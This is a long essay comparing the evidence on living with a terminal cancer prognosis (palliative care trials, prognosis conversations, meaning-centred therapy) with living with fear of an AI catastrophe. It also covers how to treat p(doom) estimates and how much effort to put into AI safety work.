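Doctors are much surer that some cancers are incurable than they are about how long a patient has. Many patients with these cancers are less sure that they can't be cured. Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012), in *Patients’ Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, studied 1,193 Americans with lung or colorectal cancer that had already spread at diagnosis. All had chosen chemotherapy, which at that time could extend their lives by weeks or months but not cure them. When asked how likely chemotherapy was to cure their cancer, 69% of the patients with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer gave an answer other than "not at all likely".

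These figures include people who answered "a little likely" or "don't know", so some of them may have had only faint hope. Weeks and colleagues had no record of what doctors had told their patients, and could not tell how many patients understood the truth but preferred not to say it to an interviewer. *Accuracy of curability expectations in patients with gastrointestinal cancers* offers three possible explanations for such answers: poor communication, a choice not to believe the prognosis, and optimism as a way of coping.

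The patients who rated their doctors' communication most highly had almost twice the odds of giving an inaccurate answer as those who rated it lowest. Patients may give higher ratings to doctors who leave room for hope, or hopeful patients may rate everyone generously. Family caregivers can be more hopeful than patients. In a small study, *Patients and family caregivers report high treatment expectations during palliative chemotherapy*, 21% of patients and 36% of caregivers expected the treatment to cure the cancer.

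False hope of this kind can change decisions. Weeks and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with advanced cancer were willing to accept toxic treatment for a 1% chance of a cure, but not for a longer life without one, even a substantially longer life. A patient who wrongly believes she has that 1% chance may agree to months of sickness she would otherwise have refused.

### Hoping and preparing at the same time

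Clinicians use the term "prognostic awareness" for a patient's understanding of whether she can be cured and how long she is likely to live. It can change from day to day, and Vicki Jackson, Juliet Jacobsen and other palliative care specialists in Boston compare it to a pendulum. A woman may tell her nurse on Monday that she knows she is dying, and on Thursday talk about a holiday two summers away. She may still remember Monday's conversation, but thinking about death all the time is exhausting, and talking about the holiday gives her a rest from it. A good clinician doesn't correct her, and returns to her prognosis when she seems able to bear it.

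In 2003 the doctors Anthony Back, Robert Arnold and Timothy Quill published "Hope for the Best, and Prepare for the Worst" in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They had noticed that doctors and patients often act as if they must choose between the two. They recommended discussing both, by asking patients what they hope for and then what they would want in place if things went badly. A patient can start another round of chemotherapy and, in the same week, choose someone to make medical decisions if he becomes unable to. They also advised doctors not to force the conversation about preparing on patients who aren't ready for it.

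This is advice from experienced clinicians, whose article did not report a trial. Some support comes from *Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer* (Nahm, Stockler and colleagues, 2022), in which 33 Australian oncologists presented a worst case, a likely range and a best case together. If the oncologist estimated 12 months, the patient would hear a worst case of less than 3 months, a most likely range of 6 to 24 months, and a best case of 3 years or more.

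Of the patients who answered the questionnaire, 91% found this helpful and 56% said it gave them hope. It upset 41%, so at least three in ten found it both helpful and upsetting. But Nahm and colleagues had no comparison group, and all of their patients had wanted to hear numbers. The best case was realistic, though, since 13% of patients lived at least three times as long as their oncologist had estimated.

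The same habit might help someone who is frightened of AI, although nobody has tested it on such people. She could spend an evening thinking about the possibility that everyone will die, then fill in a school application the next morning for a child who may well grow up, and on the pendulum view she would not be in denial at either time.

### Why a p(doom) is a different kind of number

An oncologist bases a median survival figure on how long earlier patients lived, but there is no such record for superintelligence. A p(doom) estimate rests on arguments about whether people could control such a system, whether its developers would notice a problem in time, and whether governments would step in. People who have heard the same arguments give estimates from near zero to near certainty.

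One way to get a count is to find a group of similar events, called a reference class. None of the new technologies that people feared would end the world has done so, but no other count was possible, because an extinction would leave nobody to do the counting. Many species that met a much more capable competitor have died out. It isn't clear that superintelligence belongs in either group. Gould also had to choose a reference class, either all patients with mesothelioma or the younger ones with an early diagnosis, but both groups consisted of real patients with the same disease.

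Even when the percentages match, a terminal prognosis and a forecast of AI catastrophe describe different risks. Suppose a doctor tells each of 1,000 patients that half of such patients die within a year. About 500 of them will die, and if their deaths are independent, the total will almost certainly be between 450 and 550. Now suppose a friend of all 1,000 is 50% sure that AI will kill everyone. The average number of deaths she expects among them is also 500, but either all of them will die or none will.

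| | "Half of such patients die" | "I am 50% sure we all die" |
|---|---|---|
| Where the number comes from | Recorded deaths of earlier patients | One person's judgement of the arguments |
| Deaths among 1,000 people | Nearly always 450 to 550 | 0 or 1,000 |
| Can a person be in the luckier half? | Yes | No |
| Checking the number | Count the deaths after a year | One outcome, which nobody could record if it were the bad one |

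Gould's main comfort was that his age and early diagnosis gave him reason to hope he was in the half of patients who live longer than the median. That comfort doesn't apply to an expected AI catastrophe, because there is no longer-surviving half to be in.

A p(doom) is also much harder to check, partly because nobody would be left to check it if the catastrophe happened. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance of catastrophe by a certain date and another gives 50%. If the date passes safely, the first had given that outcome a 95% chance and the second had given it 50%. An onlooker who had trusted them equally should now trust the first about twice as much, which isn't enough to settle their disagreement. If the second forecaster had said 95% instead, the onlooker should now trust the first 19 times as much.

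A patient who is told she has incurable lung cancer usually has good reason to believe she will die of it, and is unsure only about when. People who worry about AI are unsure whether a catastrophe will happen at all, as well as when. Ruby still has a little hope, partly because there is no precedent. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* he also writes that he isn't certain enough of doom to give up and retire to the countryside.

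### Dates that move both ways

Forecasts of when AI will reach particular milestones can be checked sooner, and forecasters have revised them often. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario *AI 2027* with four co-authors. In it, AI takes over the work of programmers in 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone by 2030. Kokotajlo's own best guess was a little later than the scenario's dates. By January 2026 he and his colleagues had moved their forecast for the automation of programming to around the early 2030s, and he said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. That April, in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead moved their dates earlier.

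A reader who believed each of these forecasts would have raised their estimate of the time left by several years over one winter, then lowered it by some of those years in the spring. Patients with cancer experience something similar when they get scan results.

Good forecasters should revise in both directions, because if they expected every revision to go the same way, they could have made the change already. Christakis and Lamont's doctors, by contrast, mostly erred on the optimistic side. But forecast shifts of several years within twelve months also show that the evidence leaves the date very uncertain.

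Gould's warning about medians also applies to AI forecasts. A forecaster whose median date for superintelligence is 2030 thinks it just as likely to arrive after 2030 as before, and the later half of the distribution can extend for decades. Superintelligence may also arrive without killing anybody. Someone who treats 2030 as the year she will die mistakes the median for a fixed date and assumes that superintelligence will kill her when it arrives.

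### Estimating something that has never happened

A p(doom) still has some value. Engineers have had to estimate the risk of accidents that hadn't happened yet, and their record is mixed but useful. In 1975 a team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT estimated the chance of a meltdown in the large water-cooled reactors then used in American power plants, none of which had ever melted down. The team broke the accident into steps, such as a leaking pipe, a failed pump or an operator's mistake, and estimated the chance of each, largely from records of ordinary equipment. Combining these estimates gave about one meltdown for every 20,000 years of operating a reactor.

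Four years later the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted, after American power reactors had run for only a few hundred years in total. The estimate was probably too low, though one accident can't prove that. The breakdown into steps was more useful than the final number. The team had singled out small leaks and human error as major dangers, and at Three Mile Island a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening.

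People can break a p(doom) into steps in the same way, by asking whether anyone will build a superintelligence, whether it will have harmful goals, and whether people will fail to stop it. This is harder than what Rasmussen's team did, because there are few records for any of the steps, and a system clever enough to get past one safeguard may well get past the next. Still, the exercise shows where people disagree and which step would be worth more research.

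It may also not matter that the estimate is rough. Someone deciding whether to support safety tests for powerful AI systems will probably reach the same answer whether the chance of catastrophe is 5%, 20% or 50%. Choosing a treatment is much the same, and Stockler and colleagues advise doctors to keep their estimates rough. If enough people act on a public forecast, they can also change the outcome it predicts. A prognosis doesn't change an individual's tumour, although the outlook for a group of patients can change when a new treatment arrives, as it did for people with AIDS.

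The figure matters more for private decisions. A woman of 45 who is 95% sure that everyone will be dead in ten years might reasonably spend her pension savings. If she is 50% sure, spending them leaves her with an even chance of being alive at 55 without the money. A dying patient can prepare for the worst by writing a will and choosing someone to speak for them. After an extinction there would be no one to carry out a will, so most of the woman's practical preparation has to be for the possibility that she lives.

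## Early palliative care in lung cancer and the case for continued effort

For a long time, doctors referred patients to palliative care only after treatment for the disease had failed, and many patients took the referral to mean that their doctors had given up. In *Early Palliative Care for Patients with Metastatic Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer*, Temel, Greer and colleagues (2010) tested giving patients both kinds of care from the start. People who work on AI risk and expect to fail face a similar choice if they think looking after themselves means working less hard to prevent a catastrophe.

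### The Boston trial

Between 2006 and 2009 Temel's team enrolled 151 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. All had learned within the previous eight weeks that they had non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common kind, and that it had spread. Patients at this stage usually lived less than a year, but those in the trial were still well enough to spend most of the day out of bed.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to palliative care alongside standard cancer treatment, and 74 to standard treatment alone. Patients in the palliative care group met a specialist doctor or nurse within three weeks, and then at least once a month until they died. The clinicians asked about symptoms and mood, helped patients work out what they wanted from treatment, and coordinated their care. Patients in the other group could ask to see the palliative team, and ten did in the first 12 weeks. The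 two groups started on similar cancer treatments.

| | Early palliative care | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of life at 12 weeks (0 to 136, higher is better) | 98.0 | 91.5 |
| Symptoms of depression at 12 weeks | 16% | 38% |
| Symptoms of anxiety at 12 weeks | 25% | 30% |
| Aggressive treatment near death, among those who died | 33% | 54% |
| Median survival | 11.6 months | 8.9 months |

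The improvement in quality of life was about as large as the improvement from chemotherapy in patients whose tumours respond to it. About 18% of each group started an antidepressant, so drugs don't explain the difference in depression. Anxiety hardly differed between the groups, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes this kind of care would help with fear of AI.

The trial had several weaknesses. It took place at one specialised hospital, and nearly all the patients were white. Everyone knew who was in which group, and some of the benefit may have come from extra attention alone. By 12 weeks 27 patients had died, and 107 of the 124 survivors completed the questionnaires. The trial was designed to measure quality of life, so the longer survival was a secondary finding. Currow, Foley and colleagues (2011), in *The need for a re-evaluation of best supportive care studies*, thought the longer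 survival was probably not due to chance but wanted other trials to confirm it.

### Did patients live longer in later trials?

Temel's team thought that patients might have lived longer because their mood was better, because they used chemotherapy more sensibly, or because they entered hospice earlier. *Early Incorporation to Palliative Care (EPC)* (Allende, Turcott and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Mexico City that enrolled 146 patients with the same disease and made survival the main outcome. Median survival was 18.1 months with early palliative care and 10.5 months without it, but the researchers found no significant improvement in quality of life, anxiety or depression. These results make better mood look doubtful as an explanation for longer survival.

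Twelve of the Mexican patients, nine in the control group and three in the palliative care group, had no cancer treatment and lived for a median of 1.1 months. When the researchers allowed for this, the advantage of palliative care became small enough that chance could explain it. Chance may have put more very sick people in the control group, or the palliative team may have helped a few patients to begin chemotherapy. In the second case, comfort would have made effort possible, but the trial can't settle the question.

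Results from other trials have been mixed. In ENABLE III, described in *Individualized approach to palliative care integration*, 63% of patients who began palliative care soon after diagnosis were alive a year later, compared with 48% of those who began at least three months after it. *Quality of life for patients with advanced gastrointestinal cancer* reports on 118 patients in a trial of care at home, in which the palliative group lived slightly less long. *Nursing Roles in Early Integration of Palliative and Supportive Care* describes a trial of 136 patients with advanced cancer who had come to a hospital emergency department. Median survival was much longer among patients assigned to start palliative care there than among those who received usual care, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

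| Trial | Median survival with early palliative care | Median survival without it | How often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer, Boston | 11.6 months | 8.9 months | 2% |
| Lung cancer, Mexico City | 18.1 months | 10.5 months | 3% |
| Gastrointestinal cancers, care at home | 6.6 months | 8.7 months | 68% |
| Various cancers, emergency department | 9.5 months | 4.3 months | 20% |

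*Early palliative care for adults with advanced cancer* (2017), from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, covered seven trials with 1,614 patients. Across the four trials with survival data, the death rate was 15% lower with early palliative care, but the margin of error ran from 44% lower to 28% higher. *Effects of Integrating Palliative Care in Patients With Advanced Cancer* (2024) pooled 13 trials with 3,294 patients and again found no clear difference in survival. A larger analysis of 43 trials, covering other serious illnesses as well as cancer, found no clear difference either, according to Oncology Nursing News' *Palliative Care Offers Substantial Benefits, But Improved Survival Not One of Them*.

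So the survival benefit has not held up as a general effect of early palliative care, though it may be real in lung cancer. Patients also have little reason, on this evidence, to fear that palliative care will shorten their lives, although the margin of error in Cochrane's estimate doesn't rule out that possibility.

The gain in quality of life has held up better, but it is small. Cochrane's reviewers put it at about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the 2024 analysis at slightly less than a fifth. Neither found a clear effect on depression, so the halving of depression in Boston was probably unusual. Creangă-Murariu, Froicu and colleagues (2025) are more enthusiastic in *Timing Matters*. They found some benefit in 32 of 41 trials, most often where patients regularly saw a team with several kinds of specialist. But they did not pool effect sizes, and in most trials patients knew which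 care they were getting.

Patients may not need monthly palliative care visits. Temel, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Stepped Palliative Care for Patients With Advanced Lung Cancer*, studied 507 patients and gave one group an initial visit, then further visits only after a change in treatment or a hospital stay. Patients in this group whose quality of life fell by ten points or more moved to a visit every four weeks. By week 24, the group had averaged 2.4 visits, against 4.7 for patients on the usual monthly schedule, and their quality of life was no worse. But they spent fewer days in hospice, about 20 compared with 35, so monthly visits may have helped patients plan for the end of life.

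### A goals-of-care conversation, step by step

In a goals-of-care conversation, a clinician finds out what a patient wants from the time remaining and recommends treatment that fits. Many clinicians use the Serious Illness Conversation Guide, a page of suggested questions from Ariadne Labs, a research centre in Boston. The order of the conversation matters, because a patient can't say what he would give up for more time until he knows roughly how much time he may have.

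Suppose a retired bus driver has lung cancer that has spread to his liver. His doctor asks whether they can talk about what lies ahead, and then asks what he understands about his illness. He says the chemotherapy should clear it up. She asks how much he would like to know, and he says all of it. She tells him the treatment can't cure him, and that she hopes he has a good while but worries it could be as short as a few months. Then she stops talking, since few people can take in much more after news like that.

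When he is ready, she asks what matters most to him if his health gets worse. He wants to be at his granddaughter's wedding in June. She asks what frightens him, and he says choking, and wearing out his wife. She asks which abilities he can't imagine living without, and how much he would go through for a chance of more time. He would put up with another round of chemotherapy to reach June, but he doesn't want a ventilator. She repeats this back to him and recommends chemotherapy now, a scan after the wedding, and hospice at home if the cancer has grown. She writes the plan down, and they return to it when something changes.

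Patients' priorities can surprise even their families. In *The New Yorker* in 2010, the surgeon Atul Gawande wrote about Susan Block, a palliative care specialist whose father was considering a neck operation that might leave him paralysed. Her father told her he would want to stay alive as long as he could eat chocolate ice cream and watch football on television. This astonished her, because he was a retired professor and she couldn't remember him ever watching a game. After the operation he began to bleed, and the surgeons asked her whether to operate again. She asked whether he would still be able to do those two things. They said yes, she told them to go ahead, and he lived for another ten years.

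The evidence for using such a guide is modest. In a trial at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, published in 2019, researchers trained clinicians to use it but couldn't show that patients then received care closer to their goals. Fewer of the patients had moderate or severe anxiety or depression a few months later, though, so the conversation doesn't seem to have frightened them.

### Treatment in the last weeks of life

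Temel's team counted care as aggressive if a patient had chemotherapy in the last 14 days of life, never entered hospice, or entered it three days or less before dying. Joseph Greer, a co-author, later led a second analysis of the same patients, which *Integration of Specialized Palliative Care with Oncological Treatment* summarises. Across both groups, 62% of patients had chemotherapy in their last two months. The palliative care group had half the odds of receiving it intravenously in that period. In that group, 60% entered hospice more than a week before death, compared with 33% of the other patients.

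*Comparison of patient-reported outcomes and healthcare utilization between metastatic colorectal cancer patients* found similar results among about 200 patients. Those who received palliative care had about a quarter of the odds of chemotherapy in the last 30 days of life, and their treatment matched their stated goals far more often. They lived about as long as the others, 19.1 months versus 18.3. The study did not randomly assign patients, so people who wanted less treatment may have been more likely to seek palliative care.

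Late chemotherapy can also make a patient's remaining time worse. In another study that wasn't randomised, Holly Prigerson and colleagues reported in 2015 that patients with incurable cancer who were still fairly active had a worse last week of life if they had been on chemotherapy, and they didn't live longer.

Doctors can call treatment aggressive only in hindsight, because the 14 days are counted back from the death. The English and Welsh study of prognosis found that doctors often don't recognise a patient's last week, and someone working on AI risk would find it much harder to recognise the last weeks before a catastrophe. The time left is also a poor guide to how hard she should work. Doctors advise against late chemotherapy because it no longer helps and makes the patient ill, whereas a campaign or a safety test could still help very late.

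### Deciding how hard to work on AI risk

Applying the Boston results to people frightened of AI is a guess, but it seems reasonable to think that comfort and effort need not compete. The Boston patients saw the palliative team while having chemotherapy. A safety researcher who sees a therapist and takes Sundays off is no less committed for doing so, and she may get more done if she was close to exhaustion.

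In *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, Ruby writes that when his wife learned she had cancer, he did many things so that, if she died, he wouldn't look back and think of something he hadn't tried that might have helped. She was fine five years later. He can imagine taking the same attitude to the end of civilisation, if he could look back on it afterwards.

A widower may live with his regrets for thirty years, but after extinction nobody would be left to regret having done too little about AI. Regret could still come earlier, in a last year when people could see what was about to happen, so Ruby's test has some use. But it sets no limit on effort, since a person can always think of one more thing to try. It may also mislead families who hope that doing everything will spare them distress later. Alexi Wright and colleagues found in 2008 that relatives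 of patients who had received more aggressive care were more likely to be depressed after the death.

In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby suggests a better rule, which is to work more and play less when there is a specific hope and one's efforts can make a difference, and to give up less of the present otherwise. He credits a version of this to Habryka, another LessWrong writer, who imagined a trade between versions of the same person in different possible worlds. Before knowing which world she was in, she would agree to work hard in the worlds where her work made a difference, in exchange for more time for hobbies in the others.

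The questions from the goals-of-care conversation can help someone decide how many hours to work. Marta, an invented example, is 38 and tests AI models for dangerous abilities. She works 45 hours a week, thinks she should work 55, and has a six-year-old son.

She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 80%, but finds she has hardly thought about how much her own work could change that figure. Her hours should depend mostly on how much it could. She hopes to see a law that requires models to be tested before release, and she hopes her son will remember her being around. She is afraid of missing something dangerous because she is tired. She would give up salary and some weekends, but not sleep, and she would miss her son's bedtime only for a few weeks a year.

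Suppose she gets 35 useful hours from a 35-hour week, 42 from a 45-hour week, and only 46 from a 55-hour week, because she makes mistakes when she is tired. Suppose also that a useful hour counts five times as much as usual in eight of her 48 working weeks, when legislators are drafting the law or a company is waiting for her results. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic would work with real ones.

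| | Steady | Varied | Flat out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a week in the 40 ordinary weeks | 45 | 35 | 55 |
| Hours a week in the 8 important weeks | 45 | 55 | 55 |
| Hours worked in the year | 2,160 | 1,840 | 2,640 |
| Useful hours, counting the important ones five times | 3,360 | 3,240 | 3,680 |

If she varies her hours, she loses less than 4% of the effect of her present routine and gets 320 hours back. Working flat out would achieve the most, about 14% more than varying her hours, but it would take 800 more hours, most of them evenings and weekends with her son. She has already said that she would give up his bedtimes only for a few weeks, so she chooses to vary her hours.

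The weak point is that she has to recognise the important weeks, and a frightened person may think every week is important and work flat out anyway. She could ask a colleague to say which weeks count. The stepped trial suggests, though only by analogy, that she could also go through the questions again whenever her job or the outlook changes, and more often if she starts sleeping badly.

### Who bears the cost

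A patient who accepts chemotherapy suffers the nausea and gets whatever extra life it brings, so she can weigh one against the other. Marta's work is different because she bears most of the burden and everyone would share the benefit.

Suppose that her whole career raises humanity's chance of survival by one in a million, and that she would live 40 more years if there were no catastrophe. On average, her work adds about 21 minutes to her own life. A patient would be right to refuse a day of chemotherapy for that gain. But with eight billion people alive, the same increase saves 8,000 lives on average, so the work can still be worth doing if she cares about other people. Ruby reasons in the same way about a small chance of a very good future.

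The one-in-a-million figure is the doubtful part, because Marta has no trial to show whether her work helps. It might do harm, for instance if her tests reassured the public about a model that was dangerous in ways she hadn't checked. Suppose her work is 51% likely to help and 49% likely to do equal harm. The average gain then falls from 8,000 lives to 160, which is still a lot for one career. If the two chances were reversed, her hard work would lose 160 lives on average. When the odds are this long, an afternoon spent finding out whether the work helps may do more good than another month of doing it. Counting progress in log odds doesn't avoid the problem, since a bit in the wrong direction is easy to mistake for one in the right direction.

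Marta's position is more like a living kidney donor's than a patient's. The donor has an operation she doesn't need so that somebody else can live. Hospitals allow this, within limits. In the United States the donor has an advocate who is independent of the recipient's doctors and looks after her interests alone. She can change her mind up to the moment of surgery. Surgeons won't take an organ that she can't live without, even if it would save several people.

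Marta probably has no advocate of this sort. If her employer also believes that everyone's life is at stake, he has a strong reason to accept every hour she offers. A friend outside the field or a doctor could do some of the advocate's job. She should also be free to stop. Ruby writes that a good person doesn't quit while there is still some chance, and that thought may keep him going. But a woman who works on the problem for ten years and then goes back to teaching has done nothing wrong. Most people would say the same of someone who decides against giving a kidney.

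Some of the burden falls on people who never agreed to it. The donor gives her own kidney, but Marta's overtime also takes evenings from her son. He would benefit if she succeeded, as everyone would, but he is too young to decide whether the exchange is fair. Missing his bedtime would be easier to justify for the eight important weeks than for the whole year, and she would have to tell him when it would end.

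## Meaning-centred psychotherapy for advanced cancer

The palliative teams in the Boston lung cancer trial treated symptoms and helped patients decide what they wanted from the time left. Some patients have little pain and a sensible plan but still see no point in their remaining months. William Breitbart, a psychiatrist at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, developed meaning-centred psychotherapy for such patients. This short, structured therapy helps people with advanced cancer keep or find a sense of meaning.

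### Viktor Frankl and the four sources of meaning

Breitbart took his main ideas from Viktor Frankl, a Viennese psychiatrist who survived Auschwitz and other Nazi camps but lost his parents, his brother and his wife. In *Man's Search for Meaning* (1946) Frankl wrote that prisoners with something to live for, such as a child abroad or an unfinished book, tended to hold out better, though he admitted that survival depended mostly on luck. His theory, much of which he had worked out before the war, was that the wish for meaning is one of the strongest human motives and that a person can find meaning up to the last moments of life.

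Frankl named three ways of finding meaning: making or doing something, experiencing something or loving someone, and choosing an attitude towards unavoidable suffering. Breitbart calls these the creative, experiential and attitudinal sources of meaning, and adds a historical one, the story a person inherits, continues and hands on.

In *Meaning-Centered Psychotherapy and Cancer*, published in Psychiatric Times, Breitbart and four colleagues attribute the feeling that life is meaningless to a loss of contact with these sources of meaning. The therapist helps the patient find them again and turn to another when illness makes one unavailable. A man who can no longer build furniture may still enjoy watching his daughter do it. The therapists describe this as moving from ways of doing to ways of being.

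### The eight sessions

In the group version, eight to ten patients meet once a week for eight weeks. The therapist introduces an idea, and the patients answer a question about it, in writing if they can, and discuss their answers. *Spanish Adaptation of Meaning-Centered Psychotherapy for Participants With Cancer* (Marco, Llombart and colleagues, 2022) gives the order of the sessions.

| Session | Topic | What patients do |
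|---|---|---|
| 1 | What meaning is and where it comes from | Describe one or two moments when life felt especially meaningful |
| 2 | Identity before and after cancer | Give four answers to "Who am I?" and say how cancer has affected them |
| 3 | Historical source: the past | Recall the memories, relationships and traditions that shaped them |
| 4 | Historical source: present and future | Draw a lifeline, and think about what they have achieved and would like to pass on |
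| 5 | Attitudinal source | Talk about the limits that cancer has set, including death, and how they want to meet them |
| 6 | Creative source | Talk about their responsibilities, and about times when they needed courage |
| 7 | Experiential source | List ways in which love, beauty and humour connect them with life |
| 8 | Ending | Present a personal project and talk about their hopes |

The project is usually something the patient has long wanted to do but hasn't. The individual version covers the same material in seven sessions.

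Psychiatric Times describes a 40-year-old doctor with advanced pancreatic cancer who doubted that the therapy could help him. In the session on identity, he saw how much it hurt to be a patient when he had always been the one giving care, and was frustrated that nobody could fix that. In the next session, on his upbringing, he realised that his family had taught him to be perfect and to fix things, and that he could respond differently. He began to let life at home be messier, and he accepted help partly because he wanted his child to see him do it. The people who developed the therapy chose this case, so it shows how the therapy is meant to work but is weak evidence of how often it does.

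They don't offer it for severe depression. Those patients need other treatment first, such as medication.

### The trial of the group version

According to *The Present State of Existential Interventions Within Palliative Care*, Breitbart's team first tested the group version by randomly assigning 90 patients to meaning-centred groups or ordinary support groups. Spiritual wellbeing improved more in the meaning-centred groups. For the larger trial, published in 2015, the team approached or screened 3,291 people, and about one in thirteen agreed to take part. They randomly assigned 132 patients to meaning-centred groups and 121 to support groups, where patients shared their worries and advised each other. This was a harder test than comparing the therapy with no therapy.

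Many patients were too ill or too busy to attend. About a third never came to a session, half completed the questionnaires at the end of treatment, and 40% completed them two months later. The table shows the average scores of those who attended at least one session.

| | Before | After treatment | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (0 to 63, lower is better), meaning groups | 16.4 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
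| Depression, support groups | 12.8 | 10.5 | 9.8 |
| Quality of life (0 to 10, higher is better), meaning groups | 6.4 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Quality of life, support groups | 7.2 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| Spiritual wellbeing (0 to 48, higher is better), meaning groups | 29.6 | 34.0 | 33.8 |
| Spiritual wellbeing, support groups | 33.8 | 35.5 | 35.9 |

Patients in the meaning groups improved more, and their gains had hardly faded two months later. But they had started out worse, and they finished roughly level with the support groups or slightly behind. People who score badly on one test tend to score better on the next, even without treatment, so some of the extra improvement might have happened anyway. Breitbart's team acknowledged that the initial difference could have affected the results.

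When the team analysed everyone they had assigned, without adjustments, the meaning groups still improved more in quality of life, depression and hopelessness. The advantage in spiritual wellbeing, one of the two main outcomes, shrank enough that chance could explain it. As in the Boston trial, anxiety did not differ clearly between the groups.

Christian and Jewish patients were less likely to drop out than patients with another religion or none. That may matter for people like Ruby, who gave up the religion of his youth, although the therapy doesn't require belief in God.

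### The individual version and later reviews

A group can't reschedule for one member's chemotherapy, so the team also developed an individual version. *Pilot Randomized Controlled Trial of Individual Meaning-Centered Psychotherapy* (Breitbart, Poppito and colleagues, 2012) compared it with massage. More patients stayed than in the group trial. After treatment, 65% completed the assessment, and 56% completed another two months later. Patients who had the therapy did better at first, but Marco and colleagues note that the improvement did not last until the second assessment.

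The team then ran a larger trial, reported in *Individual meaning-centered psychotherapy for the treatment of psychological and existential distress* (2018). They randomly assigned 321 patients with advanced cancer to the therapy (109), supportive psychotherapy (108) or a somewhat improved version of usual care (104), and gave the last questionnaires at 16 weeks.

The results are effect sizes (d), the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. With an effect size of 0.2, the average treated patient does better than about 58% of the comparison group.

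Meaning-centred therapy did better than usual care on five of seven outcomes: quality of life, sense of meaning, spiritual wellbeing, anxiety and the wish to hasten death. Effect sizes ranged from 0.1 to 0.34. It did better than supportive psychotherapy on only two outcomes, quality of life and sense of meaning, with an effect size of 0.19. The team concluded that the benefits appear to be unique to this therapy. That is a little generous for two outcomes out of seven, but supportive psychotherapy didn't clearly do better than usual care on any outcome.

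Other reviewers mostly agree that the therapy helps, but disagree about how much. Vos (2015) reviewed trials of existential therapies, which deal directly with death, freedom and meaning. The trials were few and of low quality, and the best results came from structured work on meaning with physically ill patients. A meta-analysis summarised in *Spiritual Care in Serious Illness* found clear improvements in the sense of meaning, and smaller ones in quality of life, spiritual wellbeing and anxiety.

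Marco and colleagues cite much larger figures from a review by Dietrich: 0.81 for meaning in life, 0.60 for quality of life and about 0.5 for anxiety and depression. *Existential Insights in Cancer* reports 0.81 as the result of a single trial comparing the group version with usual care, so the two figures may not be independent.

Some of the most encouraging results come from cancer survivors. In a trial that Marco and colleagues describe, survivors who had the group therapy were still less distressed and had a stronger sense of purpose six months later than survivors who saw only their usual doctor. Of all people with cancer, survivors are probably the most like people who are frightened of AI. They are often well enough to attend every week, and they live with a threat that may never arrive. But survivors have already been through the disease they fear.

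Rosenfeld, Cham and colleagues, in *Why is Meaning-Centered Group Psychotherapy (MCGP) effective*, pooled two trials of the group version of the therapy and concluded that patients improved because their sense of meaning increased. This kind of analysis can't rule out that a third factor, such as liking the therapist, caused both changes.

### CALM therapy and double awareness

A team at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto developed a less structured therapy, Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully, or CALM. Its therapists cover four areas, in no fixed order, as each patient needs them: symptoms and dealings with doctors, changes in the patient and their relationships, meaning and purpose, and the future, including death.

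Gary Rodin, who led the work, and his colleagues use the term "double awareness" for the ability to stay engaged in life while knowing that death is near. A woman might order bulbs for the spring and choose the music for her funeral on the same afternoon. The Boston clinicians use the image of a pendulum for patients who swing between thoughts of living and thoughts of dying. CALM therapists hope that patients can learn to move between them without panic, and sometimes to hold both at once. Ruby's advice on living with sadness about the world is similar.

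Rodin, Lo and colleagues (2018), in *Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully (CALM)*, randomly assigned 305 patients to usual care with or without CALM. Most of the patients could expect to live 12 to 18 months. Most of those assigned to CALM had three to six sessions of 45 to 60 minutes. By six months, a quarter of all participants were no longer in the trial, mainly because they had died.

On a 27-point scale, the CALM patients' depression scores were about 1.1 points lower after three months and 1.3 points lower after six (effect sizes of 0.23 and 0.29). Doctors usually consider a change important to a patient only if it is at least five points. But many patients weren't depressed to begin with, so the average doesn't show what happened to those who were. Among patients with at least moderate symptoms at the start, the odds of a five-point improvement by six months were about three times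 as high with CALM. CALM patients also felt better prepared for the end of life. The trial did not measure double awareness or include a group that received the same amount of attention without the therapy, so it can't show which part helped.

Rodin and colleagues also divided the patients by how much they feared death. CALM reduced this fear in the middle third, with effect sizes of 0.46 at three months and 0.68 at six, but had no clear benefit for those who feared death least or most. The researchers suggest that the most frightened patients may feel too overwhelmed to talk about dying. If the same is true of fear of AI, someone kept awake by it may need treatment for anxiety before a conversation about meaning can help much.

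### Demoralisation and the wish to die

Demoralisation is a state of helplessness and lost purpose that palliative clinicians distinguish from depression. David Kissane, an Australian psychiatrist, helped to establish the idea around 2000 and later developed a questionnaire to measure it. Depressed patients usually lose pleasure in nearly everything and tend to lack the energy to act even when they know what to do. A demoralised patient may enjoy an afternoon with her brother but see no reason to plan next week, and she may want to act but see nothing worth trying.

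So clinicians ask what a patient still enjoys, and what she would do tomorrow if she could. The answers don't always separate the two states, and some patients have both. Kissane's group measured both states in a pilot trial of their own six-session therapy, described in *Meaning and Purpose MaP therapy II*. They had lengthened the therapy from four sessions because patients liked the shorter version but did not clearly improve.

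Someone who expects an AI catastrophe and enjoys her weekends but sees no reason to finish her degree sounds more demoralised than depressed. She can't diagnose herself from a description, though, and depression is common enough that she should ask a doctor.

Some dying patients wish for death to come sooner. Clinicians treat this wish as a sign of distress and look for possible causes such as pain, loneliness or the fear of being a burden. In 2000 Breitbart and colleagues reported that 17% of 92 terminally ill cancer patients had a strong wish to die sooner. None of the patients who were neither depressed nor hopeless had this wish, compared with nearly two thirds of those who were both.

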